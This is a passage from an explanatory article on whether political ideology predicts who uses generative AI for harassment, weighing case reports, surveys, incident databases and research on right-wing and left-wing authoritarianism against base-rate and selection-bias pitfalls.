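# Predicting Who Uses Generative AI to Harass People: What the Evidence Supports

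## What is being predicted, and how a prediction can fail

AI-enabled harassment is the use of a text, image, audio or video generator to abuse, threaten, humiliate or impersonate a person or group. People did all of this with photo editors, fake accounts and telephones before generators existed, but it took more effort. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe how generative AI has let far more people make fake intimate images over the past decade, and how women and girls have suffered a disproportionate share of the harm.

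Companies and public bodies that try to prevent harassment that uses generative AI have to decide where to put their effort. They usually base that decision on an idea, sometimes a political one, of who the harassers are. That idea is hard to check even with good data, partly because "who does this?" can mean several different things.

### The main kinds of AI-enabled harassment

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. In April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and producing obscene images of children. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed at least six women, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. In at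 least one case he sent a fabricated sexual video of a woman to her co-workers. Prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images, real or generated, without consent. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026.

Hateful or degrading images attack a group, or a person as a member of one. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* concerns a deepfake of a local politician posted on Facebook. The Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* describes a rapid rise in such material on Meta's platforms, TikTok, X and YouTube.

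Mass-produced abusive text works by volume. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes the case of Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. A network of accounts, probably of Chinese origin, posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, then used ChatGPT to write 220 short comments to make the accusation seem to have an audience. The TikTok version of the video showed 199 comments in total.

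Impersonation falsely attributes words or actions to the victim. James Florence Jr., an IT professional in Massachusetts, took one woman's name, image and personal details and programmed at least three chatbots to hold sexually explicit conversations with strangers and give out her contact information. He was sentenced to nine years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, 2025).

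The kinds overlap. Florence also posted sexual deepfakes, and the British video was an impersonation as well as an attack on refugees. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts fake content by the harm it does: defamation, psychological abuse, fraud and blackmail. Fraud is mostly a different problem, since the scammer wants money and rarely cares who the victim is. Blackmail often belongs with harassment, as when Strahler threatened to circulate explicit images of women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs.

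None of these labels describes the politics of the person who made the material. Newsday reported that, according to police and prosecutors, a former athletics director at a Maryland high school used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. (He took a plea deal in which he acknowledged the evidence without admitting guilt.) The content was racist, but the apparent target was the principal, and the original charges included retaliating against a witness. The network that targeted Baloch also wrote comments both praising and attacking the closure of the US aid agency USAID, so those comments are not a reliable guide to the makers' own opinions.

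### What a threat model is for

A threat model is a written account of who might misuse a system, how, and with what harm, and it is used to choose safeguards. The "who" matters because different offenders call for different defences. If most offenders are former partners and acquaintances who already have photographs of the victim, it makes sense to restrict the editing of real people's pictures and to handle complaints quickly. Investigators facing an organised network do better to look for linked accounts. Some developers also limit access to vetted users, which requires deciding what the vetting should look for.

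OpenAI (2025) said its approach focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. It concludes that the content alone was not decisive, and that the people behind it and their methods also need study.

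A political prior is an assumption, made before examining the evidence, about which political group is dangerous. It could be correct, but if a threat model relies on it before anyone has tested it, reviewers look harder at one group and so find more harassment there. False alarms fall on innocent members of that group, and offenders outside it get less attention.

### Three questions that people confuse

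In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 10,000 belong to a small political party. Over a year, 1,100 of the city's adults use AI to harass someone.

| | Adults | Harassers | Rate | Share of all harassers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party members | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 18% |
| Other adults | 90,000 | 900 | 1% | 82% |
| Whole city | 100,000 | 1,100 | 1.1% | 100% |

Party members are twice as likely to offend as people outside the party, but offenders from outside the party outnumber those inside it by more than four to one. A given party member will almost certainly not offend, since 98 in 100 do not.

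A newspaper could truthfully report either that party members are twice as likely as non-members to harass people or that the great majority of harassers have nothing to do with the party, but the two reports would give readers opposite impressions. Which figure matters depends on the purpose. A researcher looking for causes needs the rates, while a company trying to reduce total abuse needs to know where most of it comes from. A moderator deciding whether to close an account needs evidence about that user, which neither figure provides.

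### The terms, in round numbers

The base rate is the share of a whole population that does the thing being predicted. In the imaginary city, it is 1,100 out of 100,000, or 1.1%.

An odds ratio is the odds of an act in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The odds are 200 to 9,800 for party members and 900 to 89,100 for everyone else, which gives an odds ratio of about 2. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates when an act is rare, but can be much further from 1 when the act is common. If 80% of one group and 50% of another do something, the odds ratio is 4, though the first group is only 1.6 times as likely to do it.

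Positive predictive value is the share of those flagged by a rule who really do the thing it predicts. A rule that flags every party member picks out 10,000 people, 200 of them harassers, so its positive predictive value is 2%. (It also misses 900 of the 1,100.) A much better rule would still struggle. Suppose a questionnaire flags 90% of harassers and only 10% of everybody else:

positive predictive value = (0.9 × 0.011) / (0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 0.989) ≈ 9%

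The questionnaire would flag 990 harassers and 9,890 other people, mostly because the base rate is so low. If 20% of the city were harassers, the same questionnaire would be right about 69% of the people it flagged. As far as anyone can tell, harassment with AI is rare, so even a strong difference between groups gives only a weak prediction about individuals.

Selection bias is error that occurs because some cases are more likely than others to be noticed or recorded. If two groups each contain 100 harassers, and victims report 60 from one and 20 from the other, a researcher who has only the reports will conclude that the first group has three times as many harassers. The bias can also come from where researchers look. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes extremists of various ideologies posting images that its monitoring team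 presumes to be AI-made. Because the team set out to watch extremists, its findings can't be used to estimate what share of all harassers are extremists.

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. If six of the ten questions on a "hostility" scale are about immigration policy, a person who wishes nobody any harm can still score 60%. Counts of images have the same problem when people read them as counts of offenders. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That figure doesn't measure how many people were behind the images, because one person can create many. Strahler, for example, created more than 700.

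### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a person's conduct from a group average. For example, two imagined districts have 10,000 adults each. In the northern district, 70% vote for a certain party and police log 30 cases of AI-enabled harassment. In the southern district, 30% vote for it and police log 10 cases. Harassment is more common where the party has more voters, but the 3,000 northern adults who don't vote for it could have been responsible for all 30 cases there. The district totals could be the same whether the party's voters were responsible for every case or none, so only data on individuals can show which is true.

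People make a similar mistake when they apply an accurate group figure to an individual. In the imaginary city, party members harass at twice the usual rate, but someone who therefore treated a particular member as a likely harasser would be wrong 98 times in 100. The group figure is still useful for estimating how many of 10,000 members will be harassers, but it can't identify which ones.

### Three kinds of evidence

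In a survey, researchers ask people about their views, their personality and what they have done. Of the three sources, only surveys routinely link a person's politics to that person's conduct. They can also reach offenders who haven't been caught and victims who never complained. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. Surveys are less reliable when few people have committed the offense. If 1% of people have, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten offenders. Some of them will deny it, and if ten other respondents tick the box carelessly or as a joke, false confessions will equal or outnumber true ones. An apparent link between politics and harassment might then be a link between politics and joking in surveys.

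An incident database is a collection of recorded events, each entered and classified under written rules. Coding an event means deciding whether it belongs in the dataset and which category it gets. Bengio and colleagues write that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rather than from systematic measurement. Researchers can use these databases to learn what happened, when, and by what method, but they cannot calculate a rate because the databases leave out people who caused no incident.

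They also cannot assume that the list is a fair sample, because embarrassment and fear keep some victims from reporting. Cole writes that Strahler's case reached the police because a woman reported that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. A less persistent harasser might never have come to police attention. Florence used VPNs and foreign email providers that ignore American legal requests, and his campaigns ran from 2008 to 2024. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that these cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute. Court files, and the news stories that follow them, therefore probably overrepresent offenders who were persistent or easy to trace.

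Unlike the other sources, platform and company records contain the prompts, including failed attempts. Staff can watch an operation take shape before any victim knows of it, but they often cannot tell who is typing. One user in the network that attacked Baloch claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI had no independent evidence to verify this. A company also sees only the work done on its own systems. In late 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there may be no company record.

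### The four rival views

Some people hold that right-wing ideology predicts misuse, so people building threat models should consider the right first. Others reply that people on both political sides are hostile, though to different targets, and that neither side should be singled out in advance. A third group thinks that personality traits such as everyday sadism, and attitudes towards the intended victims, predict harassment better than ideology does. Still others doubt that differences between people explain much, and think almost anyone might harass someone given an easy tool, a target and an occasion.

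## The view that right-wing ideology predicts misuse

People who expect the right to do most of the harassment usually start from older research on prejudice and political violence rather than from research on AI. They see AI generators as new tools for people whose hostility psychologists have already measured.

People who hold this view argue that harassers pick on those they think of as dangerous or inferior. Questionnaires can measure that outlook, and people on the right score higher on average and approve of aggression more. Proponents add that right-wing extremists are violent more often than left-wing ones, and that far-right activists took up image generators early and used them against migrants, Muslims and gay people. They also cite research on the accounts that spread the most AI images before the 2024 American election, which found that most of those with clear politics were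 right-wing. In their view, the findings all support the same conclusion despite gaps in each, and a company with a small safety team has to choose where to look first.

Parts of this argument are common in public debate. Ten days after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, *What data shows about political extremist violence* (Jipson and Becker, 2025) answered President Trump's claims about the radical left by arguing that right-wing extremist violence has been more frequent and more deadly. *The Slop Doctrine*, an opinion piece in The Bulwark, argues that AI images in particular should appeal to the right because they suit a politics of "mythic narratives, symbolic enemies, idealized identities, and fabricated evidence".

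### What the two questionnaires ask

Most of the psychological evidence comes from two scales. One is right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), a questionnaire measure of submission to authority, aggression on its behalf and attachment to convention. According to *Validation of the subtle and blatant prejudice towards Bolivian immigrants scale*, the psychologist Bob Altemeyer defined RWA in 1981 as these three sets of attitudes, which tend to occur together.

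*The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* gives a sample item for each set. The submission item is "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn". The aggression item is a call for a strong leader who will "crush the evil", and the convention item is a warning that giving up tradition will one day prove fatal. Some items are worded in the opposite direction, such as one in the *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of the Prejudice Against Immigrants Scale (PAIS)* that begins "Everyone should have their own lifestyle", so researchers reverse the answers to those before averaging.

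Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a questionnaire measure of how much a person prefers some groups to rank above others. The Italian researchers used the item "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups". *Social Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theories*, a study of beliefs about Jews in Malaysia, used a 16-item version that includes "To get ahead in life, it is sometimes necessary to step on other groups". Respondents usually answer each item on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is the average of their answers. Altemeyer's original RWA measure had 30 items, but many researchers now use 15 or fewer.

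The two scales predict prejudice independently and for different reasons, as *The Relationship between the Brexit Vote and Individual Predictors of Prejudice* explains. People high in RWA tend to see the world as dangerous and to dislike groups that seem to threaten the traditional order. People high in SDO care more about competition and keeping their own group dominant.

Neither scale measures how people vote. *The 12 Item Social and Economic Conservatism Scale (SECS)* reports a correlation of 0.76 between RWA and a general measure of conservatism. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, and the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so about 42% of the variation here is unshared. RWA's correlation with economic conservatism alone was only 0.52, so someone who votes for the right because of taxes may well have a low RWA score.

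### From attitudes to acts

The link between right-wing politics and prejudice is fairly strong. In the same conservatism study, fewer than 300 people rated how warmly they felt towards feminists, gay people, welfare recipients and the homeless. Their self-described politics explained 37% of the variation in their answers, a correlation of about 0.6. The list included no group that people on the left tend to dislike, which probably made the link look stronger.

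Van Assche, Dhont and Pettigrew pooled 27 samples totalling 15,252 people in *The Social-Psychological Bases of Far-Right Support in Europe and the United States*. Support for the far right correlated at 0.48 with prejudice, 0.39 with right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and 0.38 with social dominance orientation (SDO). They counted support for Donald Trump and for Brexit as far-right support, a label many of those voters would dispute.

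Hostile sexism matters more for sexual deepfakes. *A systematic review of the ambivalent sexism literature* (2023) describes it as seeing women as manipulative competitors who want power over men. Researchers also measure "benevolent" sexism, a chivalrous view of women as pure but weak. *Antecedents of Men's Hostile and Benevolent Sexism* (Sibley, Wilson and Duckitt, 2007) traced men's hostile sexism to the competitive motives that SDO measures, and their benevolent sexism to the fear of threat behind RWA. In *Group differences in the legitimization of inequality* (2024), which used five years of data on 3,384 New Zealanders, SDO helped explain the difference between men and women in hostile sexism. It had no such effect on beliefs that justify ethnic inequality, which weakens the case that SDO is a general cause of hostility.

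The broadest figures on aggression come from *A meta-analytic integration of research on the relationship between right-wing ideological attitudes* (Van Hiel, Onraet and colleagues, 2020), which combined 177 samples with 47,933 participants and found a correlation of 0.31 between right-wing attitudes and aggression. The correlation was about equally strong for hostility between groups, support for war, harsh views on punishment and approval of violence between partners. This is probably as close as pooled research comes to measuring support for harassing out-groups. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that about 60% of the more right-wing half of a population also belong to its more aggressive half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

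Van Hiel and colleagues found a weaker link with aggressive behaviour than with attitudes to violence. Gutierrez and Leaper (2023) found a similar difference for hostile sexism in *Linking Ambivalent Sexism to Violence-Against-Women Attitudes and Behaviors*. Across 141 reports, hostile sexism correlated at 0.47 with attitudes that excuse harassment, sexual assault and partner violence, but at 0.23 with what men said they had done or would be inclined to do. These correlations correspond to 22% and 5% of shared variation.

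Politics is less directly related to harassment than sexism is. If social dominance orientation (SDO) and hostile sexism correlate at 0.5, and SDO affects men's behaviour only through hostile sexism, which correlates with behaviour at 0.23, then SDO would correlate with behaviour at 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.12. It would explain little more than 1% of the variation. A man's vote is only loosely related to his SDO score, so a company could learn even less from it about whether he is likely to harass a woman with AI.

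### Violence by extremists

Research on extremists avoids part of this problem because it examines what people did. *A comparison of political violence by left-wing, right-wing and Islamist extremists* (Jasko, LaFree and colleagues, 2022) uses two databases. The American one, PIRUS, covers people who became extremists in the United States and whom public sources link to ideologically motivated crime. The PIRUS sample had 1,563 people who came to public attention between 1948 and 2018, of whom 59% were right-wing, 23% left-wing and 18% Islamist. The study counted a case as violent if there was strong evidence that the person had conspired to kill or injure someone, even if the plot failed. It counted vandalism, fraud and illegal protest as non-violent.

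The study's other source was the Global Terrorism Database, which supplied 71,979 attacks by 523 groups between 1970 and 2017. The analysis excluded attacks with no known perpetrator, groups with fewer than five attacks, and purely separatist groups. It measured whether each attack killed anyone, and the statistical model allowed for some groups and countries having deadlier attacks than others.

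| | Left-wing | Right-wing | Islamist |
|---|---|---|---|
| US extremists: probability that the case was violent | 33% | 61% | 62% |
| Attacks worldwide: probability that someone died | 23% | 35% | 55% |

In the American data, left-wing extremists had 68% lower odds of violence than right-wing ones (an odds ratio of 0.32). When Jasko and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education, criminal record, decade and other factors, the ratio fell to 0.18, so those differences do not explain the gap. Worldwide, compared with right-wing groups, the odds ratio for a deadly attack was 0.55 for left-wing groups and 2.31 for Islamist ones. In the University of Maryland's *UMD-Led Study Shows Disparities in Violence Among Extremist Groups*, LaFree summed up the result by saying that "right-wing actors are significantly more violent than left-wing actors".

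That is a solid finding about extremists. But everyone in the American sample was already an extremist, so nobody can use it to estimate how likely an ordinary conservative or socialist is to become violent. It also doesn't mean that the right attacks more often everywhere. In the worldwide sample, left-wing groups carried out 45% of the attacks and right-wing groups 6%. Jasko and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether right-wing causes attract more aggressive people or make their followers more aggressive.

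The bigger difficulty is that harassing people with AI is different from the violence the study measured. Someone who makes degrading pictures of refugees but has no plan to injure anyone would not meet its definition of violence. If the database included that person at all, it would presumably class them as non-violent, as it does two-thirds of the left-wing extremists. The gap in violence therefore can't be assumed to apply to harassment. This doesn't suggest that the left harasses more either, since most of those left-wing cases involve quite different offences. The data are also getting old. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) counted more left-wing than far-right attacks in 2025, for the first time in over 30 years, though the left-wing total rose from a very low level.

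### What the far right makes with generators

Plenty of evidence shows that people on the far right use AI generators to produce hateful material. Crichton and Torres (2026), in *Re-generating hate*, take examples from the 2023 Dublin riots and the 2024 unrest after the murder of three girls in Southport, England. They argue that generative AI is becoming a regular part of far-right propaganda, and that commercial image models often remove the most explicit signs of hatred but keep the underlying bias. A 2026 conference paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Far-right Visual Communication on Social Media*, describes right-wing actors as early adopters, from activists posting images to Donald Trump sharing videos on Truth Social. Sibley and Bowes, in *Exploiting the Algorithm*, report that Grok has become popular with the British extreme right for malicious purposes.

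The pattern extends beyond Europe and America. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Hate in India* (2025) sorts hateful AI images into several types, including conspiratorial, exclusionary and sexualised ones, and examines how Hindu far-right media helped spread them. Buarque's *The Weaponisation of AI* (2025) examines images that circulated around the Southport riots and illustrated the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with migrants. During those riots, crowds harassed people they took to be migrants, particularly Muslims.

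*The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) examines one of the larger collections, 883 posts with AI-made content, including 102 music videos. It was published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that monitors extremism. Common targets were refugees, immigrants, LGBTQ+ and climate activists, and opposition parties. Some of the most popular material called for "remigration", meaning the mass deportation of ethnic minorities whatever their legal status. Other posts idealised Germany or helped followers feel part of a group, so not all 883 posts were harassment. According to a companion summary, ISD's *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, individuals with no official link to organised groups widely reposted such content.

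Some established parties produce AI-generated content. EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* describes an April 2025 complaint to Italy's communications regulator, in which opposition parties said that AI images from the League, a right-wing party, were deceptive and designed to spread hate. The League replied that all its images were based on facts.

This research is good evidence that the problem exists in several countries, and threat models should include it. It can't show that the far right does this more than anyone else, because ISD drew its sample only from the far right. To compare groups, researchers would have to search for the same kind of abuse in the same way on all sides and know how many people on each side could have posted it.

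Even the politics of the people who make far-right AI content can be uncertain. TRT World reports that Tommy Robinson, a British anti-immigration activist, posted someone else's AI videos about the supposed decline of Western cities, and that TikTok banned the creator's account. Novara Media's *The Far Right Likes to Hallucinate Threats. So Does AI*, a commentary from the left, describes workers in poorer countries who pose as neo-Nazis on X because the platform pays for attention. If this is common, some far-right content reflects its audience's politics more than those of the person who generated it.

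### Who spreads AI images at elections

Researchers who collect posts from all sides avoid most of this selection bias. In the best-known example, *Synthetic Politics*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 presidential election on X. They found that AI had generated about 12% of the images shared, and that around 10% of the users who shared AI images shared 80% of them.

They then classed the top 1% of users as "superspreaders", using a score that reflected both how many AI posts a user made and how popular they were. Each user's score was the largest number *h* for which the user had posted at least *h* AI items that each received at least *h* retweets. A score of 10 meant that at least ten of the user's AI posts had ten or more retweets each. An earlier version of the study, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), reports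 figures for July to September 2024. Of 128 image superspreaders, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. Among superspreaders of AI-written text, the two sides were almost level, at 77 to 74.

Of the image superspreaders with clear politics, 73% were on the right. Whether that is disproportionate depends on who was posting election images on X at the time, and Chen and colleagues did not make that comparison. If 73% of those people were right-leaning, the superspreaders would resemble the others posting election images. Supporters of the view can fairly reply that an audience that leaned heavily right should have produced more right-wing text superspreaders too. But the image accounts were unusual in other ways. About 83% paid for X's Premium service, and superspreaders in general were more likely than other users to behave like automated accounts. Image superspreaders'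 language was no more toxic than that of other people who shared AI images.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) make the missing comparison in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They analysed 187,778 posts with images from six days around the vote and had a language model infer each author's politics from five recent posts. They used "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, sexual or not. The table shows the share of each side's posts that their detector flagged as deepfakes.

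| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6.45% | 9.70% |
| Bluesky | 1.95% | 1.71% |
| All platforms, including a few Reddit posts | 3.87% | 9.24% |

The abstract gives slightly different overall figures, 4.42% and 8.66%. Overall, right-leaning posts were 2.4 times as likely to contain an AI image. On X alone they were 1.5 times as likely, and on Bluesky there was almost no difference. Much of the overall gap came from where people posted. About 94% of the right-leaning posts and 42% of the left-leaning ones were on X, where AI images were common on both sides.

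The Bluesky figures are rough, partly because the detector flagged only 53 posts on the right. It also wrongly flagged 0.8% of genuine images in a test. Because Bluesky has so few AI images, that error rate could account for about two in five of the posts flagged there. The difference on X is too large to dismiss as easily.

But most of these images did little harm. Livernoche and colleagues classed about half of them as benign or non-political, and harmful political images received only 0.12% of all views on X. Right-leaning accounts posted more conspiratorial material, though the mix of purposes was broadly similar on the left and right.

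The most direct evidence about hostile use comes from *The Meme Is the Message*, a 2026 conference paper by Chang, Chen and colleagues that examined 239,526 Instagram images from April to August 2024. Democrat-leaning users tended to use AI to support their own side, while Republican-leaning users more often used it to attack the other. This supports the view better than a count of AI images does, but an attack could be a cartoon of a rival candidate, which is ordinary campaigning. These studies also cover only public posts about elections, so they would have missed James Strahler, who sent a fabricated sexual video of a woman to her co-workers.

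### What holders of the view reply

Supporters of this view reply that far-right images are more than propaganda, because a picture that depicts refugees as criminals or vermin degrades real people even if it names nobody. This is a good reply, since attacks on groups are one form of AI-enabled harassment, and some of the German and Indian material fits that description. It doesn't apply to sexual deepfakes of former partners or classmates, whose makers' politics are usually unknown.

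Proponents of this view answer that even a weak link between attitudes and acts matters across millions of users. They add that AI generators may strengthen the link, because someone who would never have spent an evening editing a photograph might type a sentence. That is plausible, but the studies of sexism and aggression did not test it. It would also apply to hostile people of any politics, so it is a reason to expect more harassment overall, but only perhaps a larger share from the right.

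People who hold this view answer the charge of selection bias by saying that researchers watch the far right for good reason, given its record of violence, and that the studies covering both sides also found the right ahead. The second point holds for X and Instagram. But those studies compared AI images and political attacks rather than harassment, and the difference was modest when Livernoche and colleagues looked at each platform separately. To show that the right harasses more, researchers would need to ask the same people about their politics and what they have done with AI, or search for abuse on both sides by the same rules.

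Some people who hold this view fall back on the more modest claim that even an uncertain difference is useful when a company must decide what to test first. That is reasonable for hateful images of migrants and Muslims. The company can test whether its generator will produce such images without knowing or guessing how any of its users vote.

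## The view that hostility runs on both sides

People who hold this view think that left and right dislike their opponents about equally, but that psychologists, most of whom are liberals, have paid far more attention to the dislikes of conservatives. They see this as a general weakness in the case against the right. For example, the researchers who asked people how warmly they felt towards feminists and welfare recipients would probably have found liberals colder than conservatives if they had asked about evangelical Christians, police officers and the rich instead.

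### How a questionnaire can favour one side

Psychologists can build a political difference into a scale by the questions they choose. Quillette's *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021), an opinion essay, uses the example of early racism questionnaires, in which researchers asked about affirmative action, welfare reform and busing children to integrate schools, and scored any departure from the liberal position as racist. Someone who opposed busing because the journey took an hour would get the same score as someone who opposed it out of contempt for Black families. If conservatives score higher on such a scale, part of the difference reflects their opinions on policy.

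The right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale has a similar problem, because a religious traditionalist will score higher than a secular liberal on its questions about convention. Answers about obedience can also depend on who is in power. In *Left-wing support of authoritarian submission*, Winter, Riordan and colleagues (2022) studied New Zealand during the pandemic, when Jacinda Ardern's left-leaning government used police roadblocks and other strict controls. Authoritarian aggression and conventionalism kept their usual relationship to politics, but submission to authority did not.

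Another criticism is that few people agree with the statements on these scales. The newsletter essay *Why isn't everyone a leftist like us?* says that in data its author has seen, fewer than 10% of people score above the midpoint for RWA or social dominance orientation (SDO). If liberals averaged 1.5 on a seven-point scale and conservatives averaged 3.5, scores would correlate strongly with politics even though the typical conservative also rejected the statements.

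Bob Altemeyer, who devised the RWA scale, also wrote a left-wing version. Few people scored above its midpoint, so he concluded that left-wing authoritarians barely existed. Later researchers replied that the midpoint means little, because even people who have plenty of the trait will score low on a scale made of extreme statements. If they are right, low scores are no reason to dismiss the right-wing scales either.

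The choice of questions probably explains part of why the right scored higher, but not all of it. Some of the aggression that Van Hiel and colleagues measured, such as support for war, is close to conservative policy. But right-wing views were linked about as strongly to approval of violence between partners, which no mainstream party supports.

### Changing the target

The ideological-conflict hypothesis is the idea that liberals and conservatives are both intolerant of groups whose values clash with their own. In *The Ideological-Conflict Hypothesis*, Brandt, Reyna and colleagues (2014) based it on work by three independent laboratories, which had found similar levels of intolerance among liberals and conservatives.

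The laboratories got this result by asking about groups from across the political spectrum, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked about groups on the left or associated with it. Conservatives disliked atheists and poor people about as much as liberals disliked evangelical Christians and the wealthy, according to a summary by Crawford and colleagues (2015). The pattern appeared in both representative and convenience samples, and the studies covered political intolerance and discrimination as well as prejudice.

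Crawford and colleagues (2017) attribute the hostility on both sides to clashing worldviews, including the belief that the other group has different values or threatens one's own. People high in openness to experience also express prejudice towards those who don't share their beliefs, even though this personality trait might be expected to protect against prejudice. Liberals tend to score higher on it.

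Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for more political diversity in universities, says conservatives tend to be intolerant of atheists, Black people, feminists, gay people, illegal immigrants and welfare recipients, among others. It says liberals tend to be intolerant of big business, Christian fundamentalists, Mormons, the military, the police, rich people and white people.

The finding that the two sides are equal also depends on which groups are on the list. A researcher who added five more groups that liberals dislike would find liberals more hostile overall, and there is no natural list of all the groups in a society. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a person's politics predicts whom they dislike more reliably than how much they dislike people in general.

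A fake video can humiliate a police officer or a churchgoer much as it can anyone else. Critics can fairly argue that contempt for the poor does more damage than contempt for the rich, who have money and lawyers to protect them, but this difference matters less for AI-enabled harassment.

### An authoritarianism scale for the left

Left-wing authoritarianism (LWA) combines hostility to hierarchy, support for censoring opponents and a wish to impose left-wing values, and is measured by questionnaire. Psychologists argued for decades about whether it existed, and Altemeyer compared it to the Loch Ness Monster. In *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, Costello, Bowes and colleagues (2020) suspected that earlier researchers had missed it because they looked for a mirror image of the right-wing kind. People who want to overthrow the existing hierarchy don't submit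 to established authority, so they score low on a scale that includes submission as an essential trait.

The team drew up 108 statements, based on earlier theories and on advice from psychologists, political scientists and philosophers. They gave successive versions to six samples totalling 7,258 people, dropped statements that worked badly and wrote new ones. They also used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer in similar ways. The final scale has 39 statements in three groups of 13:

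| Part of the scale | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Revolutionary aggression | "The rich should be stripped of their belongings and status." |
| Anti-conventionalism | "All political conservatives are fools." |
| Top-down censorship | "University authorities are right to ban hateful speech from campus." |

To check the scale, they compared it with other measures, more than 60 in the version published in 2022. People high in LWA tended to be dogmatic, to excuse harm to political opponents and to enjoy their misfortunes. Once the team allowed for political views, the links between LWA and other traits closely resembled those for RWA. "It's a mistake to think of authoritarianism as a right-wing concept", Costello told Emory University (2021).

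The team also tested behaviour by asking about 500 people to choose 11 puzzles for a stranger, who would supposedly win $35 by solving them all within ten minutes. Each person first saw a made-up Facebook profile that presented the stranger as a political ally or opponent. The puzzles they chose would have taken 9.7 minutes on average for allies and 13.7 minutes for opponents. The left and right did not differ significantly in how much they favoured allies. People high in LWA, RWA or SDO favoured allies more strongly, but once the researchers controlled for political views, only LWA and SDO still had an effect, and it was small.

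The puzzle task is closer to online harassment than any attitude question is, since people could harm a political opponent anonymously and without losing anything themselves. But the researchers set up the opportunity and required everyone to choose some puzzles, and doing that is very different from deciding, unprompted, to make a degrading picture of someone.

Finally, the team surveyed 834 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked about violence during the 2020 protests over police killings of Black Americans, and about any use of force for a political cause in the past five years. The odds ratios below are for each one-unit rise in LWA.

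| What people reported | Number who reported it | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence during the 2020 protests | 19 | 2.26 | 1.43 to 3.57 |
| Force for a political cause | 12 | 2.84 | 1.18 to 6.84 |

A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Because only 12 people reported using political force, the interval for left-wing authoritarianism is wide, running from a slight increase in the odds to an almost sevenfold increase. For right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), the odds ratio was 1.83, with an interval of 0.82 to 4.10. The two intervals overlap so much that the survey can't show which kind of authoritarianism better predicts force. Costello and colleagues removed everyone who failed an attention check, which reduces the risk from careless answers, but a few false confessions among the 12 could still change the results.

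Asking about the protests also made a link with the left more likely, because the protests were for a left-wing cause. Someone on the right who was just as ready for violence had less reason to be there. The study suggests that LWA is related to violence against the state, but it provides little evidence about how the left and right compare.

The new scale has a similar item-content problem. One statement is that political violence can be "constructive" if it serves social justice, so a link between LWA and support for political violence is partly circular. The reports of actual violence are less open to this objection. The statement about banning hateful speech describes a policy that many mild-mannered liberals support. Costello and colleagues tried to avoid statements that measured only left-wing opinions, but it is hard to separate a political trait from political opinions, whether on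 the left or the right.

Costello warned in PsyPost (2021) that the study doesn't mean left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism are "equally prevalent or equally dangerous". A score of 4 on one scale isn't equivalent to a score of 4 on the other, so researchers can't compare averages to find out which side is more authoritarian. In *The curious case of left-wing authoritarianism*, Conway, McFarland and colleagues try to reconcile believers and sceptics by distinguishing authoritarian people from authoritarian norms. A movement might attract authoritarians while its norms discourage them from acting that way, so a trait found on both sides could lead to different conduct.

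### Do both sides judge evidence unfairly?

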